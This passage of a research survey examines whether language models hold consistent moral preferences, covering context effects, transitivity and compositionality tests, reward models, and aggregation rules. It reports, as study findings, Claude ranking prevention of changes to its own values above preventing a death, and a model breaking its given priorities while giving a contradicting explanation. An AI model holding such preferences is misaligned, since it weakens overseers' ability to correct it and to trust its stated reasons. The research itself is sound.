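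The overall order of the outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but in the average model, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. In Claude's rankings for the school essay, preventing a change to an AI system's own values ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. This was true for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

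Trhlik and colleagues then measured how much exchange rates varied across the five contexts. They set the score of "no change" to zero, calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's score by another's, and compared the largest rate with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smallest model, to 3.68 for Claude. For comparisons between lives and large sums of money, it was 1.89.

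Some of this movement must be chance, because the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if the context has no effect. The ratio is also unstable when its denominator is close to zero. But a separate experiment in which the models ranked countries suggests that context has a real effect. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the setting that controls how random the answers are.

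The 2.47 figure doesn't apply to the ten-to-one rate for Japanese and American lives, because the two studies define "exchange rate" differently. Suppose one life scores 2.2 in one country and 2.0 in another. The ratio of the scores is 1.1, but on a logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.2, it takes exp((2.2 − 2.0) / 0.2), or about 2.7, lives in the second country to match one in the first.

The experiment also can't show whether the models add up harms across people. Its outcomes about human life each describe one death averted or one year of life added, so the number of people never changes. It does show that the tests need a fixed context. If a model compares arms with a death in one task, a news article, and fingers with a death in another, a Reddit post, the change of task alone could cause a cycle.

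A model's answers may not guide what it does, even when they are stable. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* repeated the paired choices with seven recent models and again found consistent preferences, such as for saving more lives. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for some outcome. The entries were no better when the outcome was one the model had preferred, even if it would save 1,000 lives. Telling the models to try harder did improve their work.

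That result is evidence against reading the scores as goals that a model pursues. It matters less for a system used only to answer such questions. If a hospital asked a model which patients to treat first, the answers would affect the patients whether or not the model worked harder for outcomes it preferred.

### Amounts of money and numbers of people

If a model gave nearly the same score to curing a thousand headaches and a hundred thousand, that might mean it had a ceiling on headaches. It might also mean that the model responds weakly to any large amount. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, studied how models respond to amounts of money. They asked ten language models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50, and described the answers with the curve

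rating = β × amount^ρ

If ρ is 1, the rating doubles when the amount doubles. If ρ is lower, each extra pound adds less than the one before.

When the nine chatbots tested rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. At ρ = 0.2, ten times as much money makes the rating only 1.6 times as strong. Two of the chatbots also rated all the amounts in one list, and ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, meaning their ratings were nearly proportional to the amount of money. When those two rated the amounts one at a time but could see their earlier ratings, ρ was between 0.34 and 0.56.

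These results do not show that language models give less weight to each additional life. All the money goes to one party, and an extra pound may matter less to someone who has already won ten. But a headache hurts just as much if a thousand other people have one, so someone can believe that extra money matters less and less to one person while believing that everyone's headaches add up in full. The ratings also can't exceed 50, so a model that rates small wins near the top of the scale can't rate larger ones much higher. Marks and Vollberg list domains other than money for future work.

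Their results are relevant to designing tests about harms to people. A model that sees "1,000 headaches" and "100,000 headaches" in separate prompts may rate them almost equally only because it has nothing to compare them with. A researcher looking for a ceiling should present the numbers both separately and together, and check whether the ratings level off both ways.

### Testing the reward model itself

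No one seems to have published any of the three tests on a reward model yet, or a study in which language models weigh a growing number of minor harms against one death. Such work could easily exist in a field this large. Of the studies described here, *CORDA* comes closest, but its trolley and transplant cases weigh deaths only against other deaths.

A reward model is in some ways easier to test than a chatbot. The researcher writes a prompt that describes one dying person and n people with headaches, adds one reply that saves the person and another that cures the headaches, and records the score for each reply. The same text normally gets the same score, so the researcher doesn't need to repeat the question. The training formula treats the gap between the scores as log-odds, so a gap of 3 in favour of saving the person corresponds to a prediction that 95% of raters would prefer that reply.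 The researcher can then raise n, or add a person to each group, and measure how the gap changes.

A reward model can also produce a cycle, even though it gives each reply only one number, because the score also depends on the prompt, which describes both groups. The reply "save the people who would lose an arm" can get a high score when the alternative is one death and a low score when the alternative is ten thousand fingers. If the researcher instead described each outcome alone and compared the three scores, no cycle could appear, whatever the network had learned.

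A reward model may give a higher score to a longer or more sympathetic reply regardless of whom the reply saves. The researcher can therefore use the same sentence for both replies, changing only "first group" to "second group". The researcher can then swap the order of the groups in the prompt. If the score follows a group's position instead of the people in it, the result doesn't show whether the model adds up harms.

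These scores could also help explain answers that chatbots already give. *CORDA* suggests that models have learned from safety training which answers earn low reward scores, and that this can override moral priorities stated in the prompt. Someone with access to the reward model could check whether it gives a low score to killing one patient to save five.

The researcher should also include a reply that declines to choose. If that reply gets the highest score, further training will push the chatbot towards declining, and the gap between the other two replies' scores will barely affect what the chatbot tells a user.

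## Testing whether a model puts unlike values on one scale

A model could let enough headaches outweigh a death and still have no consistent way to weigh fairness against loyalty. Comparing unlike values requires a scale that covers both, not just a unit for counting headaches. If a language model's choices come from such a scale, they should pass four tests.

| Test | What a single scale predicts |
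|---|---|
| Compare several values in pairs | The choices form a ranking with no cycles |
| Slightly improve one of two tied options | The improved option wins |
| Combine two considerations | Their joint effect follows from their separate effects |
| Offer a way to decline | The model declines only when the options are about equal |

One test is not enough, because a model can pass it and fail another. A model that gives honesty lexical priority over kindness, for example, will never choose in a cycle, but it will not treat any amount of kindness as making up for a lie. The test of combining considerations is the most demanding, because a model could score every option and still let one consideration change the weight of another.

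### Seven moral principles, two at a time

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in five models' choices. They gave each model pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, and it had to answer "1" or "2" to show which was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), and the US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are (loyalty).

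Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers assembled six versions of these pairs, from severe wrongs to mild ones, and presented each version in two orders, so every model produced 12 sets of 21 answers. They turned off step-by-step reasoning and read the probabilities each model gave to "1" and "2", so they didn't need to repeat any question. They then applied three standards to the answers.

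| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it (of 60) | GPT-5.2 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking agrees with every pair at least 50% of the time | 36 | 10 |
| Strict | One ranking agrees with every pair at least 90% of the time | 8 | 6 |
| Mixture | The model could be drawing a ranking at random for each choice | 13 | 5 |

Only GPT-5.2 came close to a consistent ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 met the weak standard in nine of its 12 sets but never met the strict one.

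Random answers would almost never meet even the weak standard, since only 0.24% of the possible answer patterns are free of cycles. But a model that always answered "1" would produce a perfect ranking if the researchers built the pairs from a fixed list of principles, and swapping the two situations would reverse that ranking. In one of Grok's sets, the swap almost reversed the ranking and moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least bad. Swapping the situations changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity.

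Failing the strict standard is little evidence that a model lacks a common scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one principle is chosen over another 90% of the time only if their scores differ by 2.2, so a perfectly consistent model would fail if any two principles were closer than that. The mixture standard is more informative. In both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, random noise produces a new ranking for each choice, so the 47 sets that failed this standard cannot fit either model exactly. But some may have failed by very little. For example, a model fails if it favours x over y and y over z 99.9% of the time, but x over z only 99% of the time.

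*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a mixture of rankings often predicts models' cyclic choices better than a single set of scores with noise. This is consistent with a mixture failing an exact test, because a mixture can predict the choices better than the scores do without fitting them exactly.

Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of random sets of three outcomes for the largest models, which sounds far more consistent. Much of the difference comes from the definition of consistency. A set of seven principles contains 35 groups of three, and one cycle makes the whole set fail. If each group independently had a 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of the sets would fail, compared with the 40% that did. This estimate is rough because the groups share pairs and a set that fails may contain several cycles.

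When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the weak and the mixture standards. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical rankings, with violations of physical care as the worst, followed by those of sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority and loyalty. Yet none of Gemini's separate sets had met the mixture standard.

Averaging can create a ranking from two cycles. These invented probabilities show how:

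| | x worse than y | y worse than z | x worse than z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 60% | 60% | 40% | Cycle |
| Second order | 45% | 45% | 90% | Cycle the other way |
| Average | 52.5% | 52.5% | 65% | Ranking: x, y, z |

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artefact. Averaging over the two answer orders is reasonable because it cancels a habit of answering "1", but averaging over severity levels can hide real changes in the ranking. The models may also agree about physical care and loyalty simply because the physical-care violations were more severe, as people had rated them above the loyalty violations at every level.

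### Breaking a tie

Another test comes from the small-improvement argument. The researcher finds two options, A and B, that a model chooses equally often, and then improves A slightly to make A+. Suppose the model chooses A+ over A 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it must also choose A+ over B 95% of the time, because A and B have the same score. If it instead chooses A+ and B equally often, fixed scores with Bradley–Terry noise cannot explain its choices.

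The model might still be using one scale with a different kind of noise. A and A+ have nearly the same description, so noise that raises the value of one may also raise the value of the other. A tiny difference would then decide between A and A+ almost every time but barely affect the choice between A+ and B. Testing a series of larger improvements to A is more informative, because a model that uses one scale should stop choosing B sooner than a model that treats the options as incomparable.

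Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used such a series, although they didn't start from ties. They took 100 outcomes from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and had a language model write six variations of each, making seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. The models being tested then chose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

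| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. Their standard is harsh, since one changed answer out of 20 can make a model fail. A drop from 70% to 65% also creates no cycle, because the better version still wins. But a model that always rejects all seven versions passes without responding to any improvement. Reasoning helped at every size, which is the clearest result. The cycles that Wasson and colleagues found with reasoning turned off may therefore be less common when models can reason before answering.

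### Adding one deed to another

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested whether the effect of two moral considerations together can be predicted from the effect of each alone. Ten models from nine developers had to choose which of two people was morally better. At first, each person had done one of 229 acts involving care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Later, each had done two acts involving different principles. The researchers turned 29,134 choices into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula in different units.

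The sum of two acts' separate ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people who had done both. This suggests that a good deed of one kind can make up for a bad deed of another. The result is weaker evidence that the values add up because, as Zhang and colleagues note, any rule that counts every act will predict such ratings fairly well.

They therefore compared pairs of acts with nearly the same total. Some pairs combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, such as suffering severe burns to save a stranger from a fire and punching a friend in an argument. Others combined two minor virtues, such as returning a lost wallet. The average totals were 2,119 and 2,120, but the first group's combined ratings were 35 points higher, enough to win 55% of comparisons instead of half. All ten models showed this difference.

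Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply add. That follows only if Elo ratings measure how much each act is worth, but they measure how reliably it wins comparisons. Suppose an extreme virtue is worth 6, a minor virtue 2 and a minor wrong −1. An extreme virtue and a minor wrong then add up to 5, while two minor virtues add up to 4, even if the two pairs have equal Elo totals. The researchers checked that no simple curve applied to the total rating could explain the difference, but a curve applied to each act's rating before adding still could.

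A test that avoids this problem gives both people the same extra act. If a model adds up a fixed amount for each act and ranks someone who did A above someone who did B, it should also rank someone who did A and C above someone who did B and C, whatever C is. A reversal would count against any sum of this kind, whatever amounts it assigns to the acts.

The study also can't distinguish adding from averaging, because everyone in the later comparisons has exactly two acts. Suppose we know only about someone's rescue, worth 6, and then learn they also returned a wallet, worth 2. Adding raises their score to 8, while averaging lowers it to 4.

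Twenty-five people answered some of the same questions as the models. When one of the two people being compared had a much higher total, respondents agreed with the models 91% of the time. In the five comparisons between someone with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and someone with two minor virtues, they agreed 62% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%. All ten models favoured the same person in each of those five comparisons.

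### When one consideration always wins

Models seem much less willing to make trade-offs when allocating kidneys. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the 28 pairs of patients that Freedman and colleagues had shown to 289 people. Two DeepSeek models always chose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old, regardless of how much the patients drank or how healthy they were. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who rarely drank.

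People usually favoured the younger patient too, but not if that patient's other disadvantages were severe. Freedman's fitted strengths imply that about 66% of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' choices to lexical priority, but a weighted sum with a large enough weight on age would give the same answers, because the patients are all either 30 or 70. A researcher could tell the two rules apart by asking the models to choose between a heavy drinker of 30 and a light drinker of 31. Strict priority for youth would select the 30-year-old, while a sum that gives one year of age a small weight would not.

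The researchers also gave models questions on which people had disagreed in the study by Boerstler and colleagues. Models often did not let drinking or the number of child dependants outweigh a difference in serious crimes, although people were willing to. When one patient was better on every feature, models and people nearly always agreed.

These results are compatible with the apparent trade-offs between good and bad deeds. A description of two acts has only two considerations, which vary in strength, while the kidney profiles repeat the same two ages, drinking habits and health conditions. The studies also tested different models, with the kidney study using mostly systems from 2024 and early 2025.

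*CORDA* examines priorities more directly by telling models which to follow. It gives ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, first without instructions and then with a ranked list of rules. One ranking puts avoiding direct harm to humans above reducing the total number harmed. The scoring formula imitates lexical priority with large weights. For three rules measured in steps of 0.1, the weights would be 220, 20 and 1, so one step on a higher rule outweighs all the lower rules combined.

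Without instructions, nine of the ten models scored highest on an order that starts with avoiding direct harm. This is weak evidence about the models' own priorities because, according to the paper, scores for different orders are not comparable. Some orders contain rules that are easier to satisfy.

The results for a single order with and without instructions are more useful. Depending on the model, between 14.0% and 27.4% of combinations of dilemma and order produced the wrong choice both times. In one such case, the order ranked human safety above robots, but Command-R 7B chose to push a worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. Its stated reason was that the robots could help in future rescues. A model's explanation can therefore appeal to a priority that its choice violates.

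*CORDA* also counts a refusal as choosing whatever happens if nobody acts. In a transplant dilemma, refusing to answer gets the same score as deciding not to kill one patient to save five, although only the decision is a moral judgement. GPT-OSS 20B refused 19.0% of prompts.

### When "it depends" is an answer

Most of these studies use forced choices, which make every pair of options look comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and took this as a sign of emerging completeness, but they had told the models to answer only "A" or "B". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports nearly perfect completeness for most models when they answer with a single token to choose between investments. Yet some of these models did not treat two identical portfolios alike. A clear answer to a forced question is therefore poor evidence that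 the model has a reason to rank one option higher.

Forced choice can also make a rare preference look common. Suppose a model is allowed to answer "it depends" and does so for 96 of 100 questions about honesty and loyalty, favouring honesty in three and loyalty in one. If the researcher drops the neutral answers, the model appears to favour honesty 75% of the time, the same result as for a model that chose honesty in 75 of the questions and loyalty in 25.

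Removing the neutral option does not reliably reveal a hidden preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes questions about whether an item is among someone's top choices when a tie leaves no definite answer. When the researchers removed the neutral option, "uncertain", almost all the uncertain answers became "yes" instead of splitting between "yes" and "no".

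Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how the answer format affected 24 models. They compared each model's ranking of 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

Dropping those neutral answers made the two rankings agree more closely. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. So few definite answers remained that the second ranking became unreliable. A ranking from forced choices can therefore predict other forced choices well, even when the model would usually decline to choose.

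The kidney study seems to show the opposite. The models it tested almost never chose to flip a coin, although people often did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Differences between the models tested can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies tested Gemma-3-4B. It chose "equal preference" in about 70% of cases in Mahajan and colleagues' study, but in Dickerson and colleagues' study it never chose to flip a coin before it was trained on human answers. The task or the wording must matter. This may be because a coin flip still decides who gets the kidney, while "equal preference" leaves the decision open.

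In some tasks, adding a neutral option has little effect on the results. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding "prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias rarely changed the models' preferences by more than five percentage points. Researchers therefore have to check how forcing a choice affects the results of each task.

A model may decline to choose because the options are nearly equal or because the values conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) treats these as different states and argues that comparisons can mislead even before anyone merges the views of different people. The slight-improvement test could help distinguish the two states. If the options are nearly equal, improving one should soon produce a choice, but if the values conflict, the model may keep declining after much larger improvements.

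### From answers to what produces them

A model's answers can change for reasons unrelated to its values. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an earlier study in which GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to divert a trolley to save five people. The original prompt named the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered "yes" only 14% of the time, but 69% of its answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered "yes" 99% of the time.

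The original prompt had produced 30% "yes" answers nine days earlier, from what OpenAI listed as the same version of the model. Himmelreich suspects that a change in the company's safety filters caused the difference but couldn't confirm it. If a researcher collects the comparisons for a transitivity test on different days, such a change could create a cycle on its own.

Translating a dilemma can also change a model's choice. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that translating 18 dilemmas into English moved eight models' choice probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average. Between two and six of the 18 majority choices flipped, depending on the model.

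Some patterns persist when the question is reworded. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley in any of Himmelreich's four versions. But GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" 7% of the time when asked whether the user should push, and 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible. Such a change isn't necessarily an inconsistency, since an action can be permissible without being advisable.

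A model's stable answers can still predict what it does in other tasks. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed models which of 72 entities they preferred, then tested the models on separate tasks.

| Behaviour | Link with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising which of two entities should get a donation | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
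| Dividing $100,000 between entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear link in two |
| Longer tasks that require several steps | No link found |

The strongest correlations are between similar questions. Asking a model which organisation it prefers is close to asking it which one a user should support, so the same learned associations could produce both answers. The weaker results on other tasks agree with *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, in which models wrote no better for causes they preferred. Slama and colleagues tested preferences between entities, so their correlations can't show whether a model weighs fairness and loyalty on one scale.

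Only a network's internal activity could show that it contains a common scale. A researcher could look for a pattern of activity that rises with both a patient's youth and good health, then strengthen it artificially. If the model uses a common scale, this should change both its choices between two ages and its choices between age and health. A pattern that merely correlates with the answers would be weaker evidence, because the network might not use it to choose.

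Arditi and colleagues (2024), whom *CORDA* cites, used interventions of this kind to trace refusal in language models to a single direction in their internal activity. This finding could help explain why a model declines to answer a dilemma, but it does not show how the model weighs one value against another when it does answer.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Dickerson and colleagues also compared four open models before and after training them on dilemma responses from 132 people, who had each answered 40 kidney questions. They trained the models on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in total, and tested them on the remaining ten.

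Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when it had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could flip a coin instead. All four models became more likely to favour lighter drinkers, as the people in the data did. They also started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip on more than 75% of the questions where the person had.

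This is good evidence that training on dilemma responses can change a model's choices. It does not show whether the training taught the models to add up considerations, because the researchers measured only how well the models predicted people's answers. To find out, they would need to run the four tests on each model before and after training, with the same wording and settings. Testing the models on new kinds of dilemma would show whether the change extends beyond dilemmas about kidneys.

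The test also needs a control, because almost any further training can change a model's answers. Researchers could train one copy of the model on the real responses and another on the same questions with the answers shuffled. A change that appears in both copies cannot come from the moral judgements in the data. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

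Researchers could also create two sets of answers to the same dilemmas, one from a weighted sum and one from lexical priority, and train a separate copy of the model on each. The dilemmas would have to include cases where the two rules give different answers. Tests that could not distinguish these two models would be of little use for models trained on human answers, where nobody knows the true rule.

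The same comparison would test *CORDA*'s suggestion that safety training makes models avoid direct harm. The benchmark used finished chatbots, so its results cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of earlier training on ordinary text. Developers who keep a copy of a model from each stage of training could give every copy the same dilemmas and see when the model starts to avoid direct harm.

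## What other rules would choose

A designer who doesn't want a system to add up harms, or to put every value on one scale, has to give it another rule. Three invented dilemmas show how much the choice of rule matters. In each, a rescuer can either save one person from death or help a larger group. The group is five people who would otherwise die, 1,000 who would become paraplegic, or a million who would each get a headache. A death counts as 100 on the earlier severity scale, and for these dilemmas paraplegia counts as 60 and a headache as 0.001.

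| Rule | Five deaths | 1,000 cases of paraplegia | A million headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Group (500 to 100) | Group (60,000 to 100) | Group (1,000 to 100) |
| Sum of squared severities | Group (50,000 to 10,000) | Group (3,600,000 to 10,000) | One (10,000 to 1) |
| Help the worst-off first | Group | One | One |
| Limited aggregation, with the half rule | Group (500 to 100) | Group (60,000 to 100) | One (headaches don't count) |
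| Abstain unless all plausible weightings agree | Group | Group | Abstain |

Squaring raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh a death, but enough headaches still do. Under the plain sum, 100,000 headaches equal a death (100 / 0.001). With squares it takes ten billion (10,000 / 0.000001), which is more than the number of people alive. Squaring might therefore be good enough in practice for headaches, but it does much less to stop moderate harms from outweighing a death. A lost finger, at 35, has a square of 1,225, so nine lost fingers outweigh a death, whereas no number would under limited aggregation with the half rule.

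A rescuer who helps the worst-off first compares the worst-off person under each choice. If the choice is between saving one person from death and saving five, someone dies either way, so the rescuer compares the next worst-off person. That person dies if the rescuer saves the one and is unharmed if the rescuer saves the five, so the rescuer saves the five. If the choice is between saving one person from death and saving 1,000 from paraplegia, the rescuer saves the one, because death is worse than paraplegia.

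The last rule depends on which weightings the designer considers plausible. The table allows any rule that raises severities to a power between 1 (the plain sum) and 2 (squares) before adding them. All of these rules favour saving the five people and preventing the 1,000 cases of paraplegia, but only powers below 1.2 favour preventing the headaches, while powers above 1.2 favour saving the one person. A power of 14 would favour saving the one person even over preventing the 1,000 cases of paraplegia, because those cases would count as only 0.78 of a death (1,000 × 0.6¹⁴). If the designer considered that power plausible too, the system would abstain in two of the three dilemmas.

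All five rules agree in the first column, so dilemmas like the Moral Machine's can't tell a designer which of them respondents follow.

### What each rule needs from training

An additive model can apply the sum of squares with only a different score function. A model that learns a separate weight for each kind of harm doesn't need the new function, because it can learn weights of 10,000 for a death and 3,600 for paraplegia. An additive model with free weights can therefore represent either of the first two rules, and the dilemma responses determine which one it resembles.

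A rule of helping the worst-off first is harder to learn as a single score. Suppose a dilemma can involve up to ten million people and a headache has a weight of 1. Paraplegia then needs a weight above ten million to outweigh ten million headaches, and death needs one above 100 trillion to outweigh ten million cases of paraplegia. Respondents' choices can't determine these weights, because if everyone always saves the life, raising the weight on a death always improves the Bradley–Terry fit.

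A designer can instead keep several rewards separate, one for each level of severity, and have the system use each one only to break ties left by the earlier ones. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that find the policies with the most of the first reward, then choose among those by the second, and so on. The paper proves that the algorithms converge and compares them with methods for constrained reinforcement learning in several test environments.

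Exact ties are rare when a system estimates its rewards from experience. If it expects 0.0300 deaths under one plan and 0.0301 under another, it will never consider paraplegia. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a 2015 method that allows small shortfalls on a higher-priority objective. But the kidney interviewee had a similar rule, to consider dependants only if years of life are "close", and it led to the cycle of Dee, Eli and Fay.

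A model of limited aggregation has to take the alternatives into account. With two options, it can use both as input and predict which one people would choose, but choices between pairs don't always settle a choice among three. In the earlier example of one death, ten lost arms and ten thousand lost fingers, the pairwise choices form a cycle, and nothing in them shows that the rescuer should save the arms when all three options are available. The training data must therefore include choices from whole menus. Ten options make 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more. A chatbot's reward model already has a suitable form, since its input includes a prompt that can describe every option, but it would still need the data.

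To abstain, a system needs several weightings instead of one, and an option to defer. The designer could train several models, let the system act when they agree, and pass the decision to a person when they don't. The option to defer could come from respondents, as it did when McElfresh and colleagues let people flip a coin to choose between kidney patients. They also fitted models to the pooled answers of 100 people and tested them on a wider group. The model in which people choose only if one patient is better on every feature had an average log-likelihood of −1.06 per answer (closer to 0 is better). Random guessing scored −1.07, and the model in which people flip a coin when the patients' values are close scored −0.87. A system that deferred whenever considerations conflict would therefore defer in different cases from people, although a designer might want it to be more cautious than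 they are.

Deferring also requires somebody who can decide in time. A hospital committee can take over a kidney decision, but a car with failed brakes can't wait for an answer, so if it abstains it stays on course.

### When rewards add up over time

When a robot or driving system makes many decisions in a row, a rule for single dilemmas can mean different things depending on whether the designer applies it at each step or to the totals.

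Suppose one patient suffers a harm of severity 50 today and another of 50 tomorrow. The plain sum is 100 whether the designer counts each day separately or totals the patient's harm first. Squaring each day's harm and then adding gives 5,000, but squaring the patient's total gives 10,000. Limited aggregation has a similar ambiguity. A harm of severity 1 that recurs every week never counts against a death if the system considers one week at a time. Over a year it adds up to 52, which is more than half of a death's severity of 100, so it does count.

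To help the worst-off first, a system must keep track of what each patient has already suffered. If one patient was in pain yesterday and the system must now cause equal pain to that patient or to another, the rule is to spare the one who has already suffered. A reward that depends only on today's pain is the same for either choice. The designer can include each patient's history in the system's description of the situation, but this makes the task larger and slower to learn.

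Shakerinava and colleagues work out when a lexical ranking can be turned into step-by-step rewards. Their main additional assumption is *memorylessness*, which means that past events don't change how the agent ranks possible futures, except that some events end the process. Together with completeness, transitivity and the independence axiom from the theory of choice under risk, it implies that the value of an event e followed by a future τ is

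u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) × u(τ)

Here u and r are lists of numbers in order of priority, and Γ is a table of multipliers that generalises the usual discount on later rewards. The agent adds up each kind of reward over time and then compares the totals in order of priority. Lexical priority therefore still works over many steps, but this method does not cover the case of the patient who suffered yesterday, because the rule that protects that patient depends on the past.

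They also study an agent for which one outcome is infinitely bad. Under their "Safety First" axiom, a prospect with any chance of that outcome, however small, is worse than every safe prospect. The agent then needs only two numbers for each plan, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. In their illustration, an agent with four steps left gives up a high reward to reduce its risk, but pursues the reward when both directions are equally risky.

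This result follows from axioms, and its consequences are severe if the infinitely bad outcome is a death. If staying in its garage would reduce the risk of a fatal accident by even one in a trillion, a delivery robot would never leave. Engineers often cap the risk instead and maximise reward within that limit. A robot with such a cap would make deliveries, but the cap alone would give it no reason to reduce a permitted risk. Shakerinava and colleagues also show that the best policies under such constraints lack convenient properties that the best lexical policies share with those of ordinary single-reward systems.

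### Many choices in a row

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that refusing to add small benefits can make everyone worse off. Suppose we can give one person an extra year of life or give a million others an extra minute each. Many people would choose the year, since a minute seems trivial. Now suppose a community of a million and one people faces this choice once for each member. If they always choose the year, everyone gains one year, but if they always choose the minutes, everyone gains a million minutes, or about 1.9 years.

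The argument is usually made against people who refuse to add, but it also counts against the sum of squares. In each choice, giving one person a year scores 525,600 squared, or about 276 billion, while giving a million people one minute each scores only a million. The squaring rule therefore picks the year every time, as does limited aggregation. The abstaining rule defers every time. The plain sum picks the minutes, and so does helping the worst-off first if everyone starts equally well off. Either choice leaves somebody with nothing, so the worst-off tie, but the next worst-off person gains a minute only if we choose the minutes. If the designer instead applies the rules to each person's total over the whole series, all five favour the minutes, because every person does better.

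One reply is that a series of choices can be wrong even if each choice is right, just as fifty doses of a painkiller in an hour are unsafe even though one dose is safe. But the doses interact in the body, whereas an extra year is worth the same to one person whatever the others receive. Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why the number of similar choices should matter.

Limited aggregation runs into the same trouble in just three choices. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, describes a rescuer who knows that all three are coming and can save only one group each day, with different people on every island. The half rule and the earlier severity scale give these results:

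| Day | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

Over the three days, the rescuer saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choice each day would have saved twice as many of each.

Wu nevertheless defends limited aggregation. A critic who uses this case as an objection must assume three principles: that a choice has the same moral status in a series as on its own, that a series is acceptable if each choice in it is, and that if a series is acceptable, so is choosing its outcome directly. Wu argues that these can't all be right, because together they conflict with ordinary judgements that don't involve adding up harms.

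One of his examples uses Chang's idea of options that are on a par. Suppose you prefer neither coffee nor tea, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea plus a dollar. You end up with one of each drink, when you could have had both and two dollars. Each choice was permissible, but nobody choosing directly between those two outcomes would take the drinks without the money.

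The example is not quite parallel, because the drinker was free to take the dollar each day, while limited aggregation requires each of the rescuer's choices. Wu has another example, in which the choices are required. You may have to accept one more second of pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but a long enough series of such seconds would add up to decades of pain, which morality doesn't require of you. This shows that each choice in a series can be required even if the whole series is not. But a critic of limited aggregation needs only the weaker claim that such a series is permitted. Wu answers that claim by appealing to cyclical preferences. Many critics already consider these a defect of limited aggregation, so this part of his reply is less likely to persuade them.

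Even if Wu is right, a designer has to decide what the system should do on Monday. If the system knows what is coming, it can compare whole plans, and it will then save twice as many of each as it would by judging each day separately. Surveys that ask about single dilemmas don't show which approach respondents would want.

### Small risks of serious harm

Joe Horton's original argument, which Wu answers, was about risk. It can be illustrated with a long corridor of buttons, each of which cures one person's headache and gives somebody else a ticket in an enormous lottery whose winner dies. Pressing one button seems fine, since people accept a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian when they drive to the pharmacy for aspirin. But pressing all of them guarantees a death in exchange for curing headaches, which limited aggregation was supposed to forbid.

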